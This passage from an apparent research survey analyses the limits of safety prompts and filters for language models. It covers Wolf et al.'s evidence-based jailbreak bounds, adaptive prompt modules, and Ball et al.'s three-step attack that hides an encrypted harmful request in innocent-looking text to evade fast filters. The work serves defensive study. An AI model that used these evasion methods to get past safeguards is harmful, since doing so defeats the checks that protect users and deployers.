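where ε is the permitted error. At *m* = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by a number with 114 digits. Petrov notes that a much shorter prefix may be enough.

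More recent work removes the need for hand-built weights in a simple case. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function that meets a standard smoothness condition. Each function needs its own soft prompt, which stays the same for every input. They also find a trade-off between the size of the prompt's vectors, their number and the width of the network. *Ask, and it shall be given*, presented at ICLR in 2025, shows that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

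A deployer cannot learn from these results whether a suitable prompt exists for Llama or Mistral, how long it would be, or whether training would find it. But the results do rule out the claim that prompts are always weaker than fine-tuning. Petrov therefore softened several statements in the thesis version of the first paper, writing that prefix-tuning "may not learn" a new task where the original had "cannot". He leaves open whether models trained on internet text can be steered this completely. If they can, attackers would benefit too, because a user's message is also a prompt.

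### The mixture argument

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence. A trained network behaves as if it were estimating which of its training tasks it faces, and the prompt shifts that estimate. They conclude that only changing the weights can overcome some limits of prompting.

An earlier paper applied a similar idea to safety. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component P₊ and a badly behaved one P₋:

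P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Text *s* in the input changes the odds between the two components according to Bayes' rule:

log odds of P₋ = log(α / (1 − α)) + log(P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*))

Text that the bad component is more likely to produce raises the odds, and text typical of the good component lowers them. With natural logarithms, the unit of this evidence is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

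If α is above zero and the two components remain different enough, an attacker can keep adding text typical of P₋ until it dominates. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where β is the least evidence that each sentence adds on average and ε is how far the model's behaviour may still be from the bad component's worst guaranteed level. In their experiments on Llama models, plausible values were 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With values of 20 and 10, and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences, even though α is only about two in a billion.

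A fixed safety prompt shifts the starting odds. In an invented example, the bad component begins 8 nats behind and each token of the attack adds 0.1 nats, so the two components are equally likely after 80 tokens. A safety prompt worth 5 nats in favour of the good component puts the bad one 13 nats behind, so the attacker needs 130 tokens, 50 more than before. A prompt worth 10 nats would add 100 tokens to the original 80, for a total of 180, but no fixed prompt would make the attack impossible.

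In Wolf and colleagues' theorem for this case, the attack length guaranteed to be sufficient also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the safety prompt. They suggest that limiting input length could therefore protect the model in theory. In the example, a cap of 100 tokens would stop the attack, but it would also stop many ordinary requests. The theorem does not show that attackers need the full length. A better attack might provide more evidence per token or work in some other way, and GCG's strings of apparent nonsense do not look much like text from a badly behaved speaker.

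The proof also needs strong assumptions. The bad component must stay bad whatever prompt precedes it, and the safety prompt must be text sampled from the good component. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a Llama 2 13B chat model as the good component and a copy fine-tuned on statements of bad behaviour as the bad one. Attack text from the fine-tuned copy turned the chat model towards the bad behaviour after a few sentences, and a safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. But the behaviour they tested was a lack of "agreeableness", which is quite different from giving instructions for a weapon.

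### A safety prompt that answers the attack

The theorem on safety prompts assumes the prompt is set before the attack and does not change. The proof does not cover adaptive prompts, which can supply more evidence for good behaviour as the attack grows. The rest of this argument about prompt modules is an inference from the same arithmetic.

Suppose the bad component again starts 8 nats behind. Each attack token adds 0.1 nats in its favor, and the module offsets 0.06 of that by strengthening its prompt. The attacker then gains only 0.04 nats per token and needs 200 tokens to close the gap instead of 80. If the module offset the full 0.1 nats, a longer attack would not narrow the gap.

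Real modules probably have a maximum strength, since a router can do no better than the strongest prompt in its pool and Sysformer always produces the same number of vectors. If a module matches the attack but can supply at most 15 nats, the components reach equal weight after 230 tokens. The adaptive prompt then requires a longer attack but does not rule it out, much like a fixed prompt worth 15 nats. Its advantage over the fixed prompt is that it need not apply the full 15 nats to harmless requests. The calculation assumes that the module recognises the attack and does not supply a permissive prompt instead.

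The closest result that Wolf and colleagues proved is about conversations, where a model's earlier refusals count as evidence for the good component and so work like a safety prompt that responds to the attack. They show that the user can still get bad behavior from the model by writing enough in each turn to outweigh its replies. This makes the inference about prompt modules more plausible. However, a module can do things that a refusal cannot, such as block the request, in which case the frozen model's mixture no longer matters.

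### What a filter weaker than the model can miss

Blocking depends on recognising the harmful request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter can do this. Their main theorem is that, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

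The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. In one type, the solver must find the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, which takes *t* squarings in a row unless the solver knows the prime factors of *n*. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 35, a solver who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can replace 2^1024 with 2^16, which gives a remainder of 16. A real puzzle uses a much larger *t* and an *n* too large to factor.

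The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request with its solution. The result looks like random bits.
2. The attacker generates an innocent text with a language model, but uses these bits for the model's random choices. If "a" and "the" are equally likely at some point, for example, a 0 might select "a" and a 1 "the".
3. The target model works out the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

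A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell an attack prompt from a harmless one, because the two have practically the same statistics. If it rejects many of these attacks, it must also reject many harmless prompts.

Ball and colleagues accept that their target model may be contrived. No ordinary language model is known to look for encrypted orders in a user's choice of articles. The theorem proves that such a model can exist, which rules out a fast filter guaranteed to work for every model. It does not show that filters fail on the models people use, and Anthropic's results with guard classifiers suggest that filters can work well on those models. But attackers who scatter a question through a computer program already exploit a similar gap in ability between the filter and the model.

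The theorem also applies to a prompt module that runs much faster than the frozen model and reads only the request. Like a filter, such a module cannot distinguish the hidden request from an innocent one, so it will supply the prompts it would give to innocent requests. Sysformer, AdaShield and the one-pass guard in Safety Context Injection are all of this kind.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that edit the prompt before passing it on, which is closer to what a prompt module does. This result relies on watermarking, a way of hiding a signal in generated text. If the signal survives a given class of edits, some model will again obey harmful prompts even after a fast filter has made such edits. The theorem covers adding a warning before the user's unchanged words only if the watermark survives that edit, even though the edit seems mild.

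One reason the theorem may matter less for prompt modules than for filters is that a safety prompt can draw on the frozen model's own judgement. For example, it might tell the model to refuse if any part of the request is harmful once decoded. Ball and colleagues' target model would ignore this instruction and carry out the request, but a chat model with safety training might well refuse.

Second, DDPO and HiRoute use the frozen model's hidden states. The theorem covers filters that lack full access to the model's internals and do much less computation than the model. These two modules benefit from computation the frozen model has already done, which may include decoding a disguised request. That helps only if the model decodes the request before DDPO computes its vector and HiRoute mixes its prompts. A reasoning model might decode it later, while writing its intermediate steps.

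### What remains in the weights

A safety prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever it learned about making weapons or committing fraud and only becomes less likely to use it. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such knowledge either. Ball and colleagues cite research in which preference training taught a model to bypass its toxic knowledge without erasing it, so a jailbreak could still bring it out.

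A deployer's safety prompt protects only the deployer's own service. Anyone who has the weights, such as someone who downloads the same open model, can run the model without the prompt. The protection can also fail inside the service if a software fault drops the prompt or an internal tool calls the model without it. Fine-tuning the model instead would at least affect every call to the tuned copy.

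A prompt's effect also depends on what the model can already do. A written prompt can supply a missing fact, such as that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas. The model must still recognize that a question about cleaning products involves both and follow an instruction to warn the user. Petrov and colleagues expect prompting to fail at translation into a language the model was never trained on, even with many examples in the prompt. Likewise, telling a model to refuse harmful requests in a language it barely understands will probably not help much.
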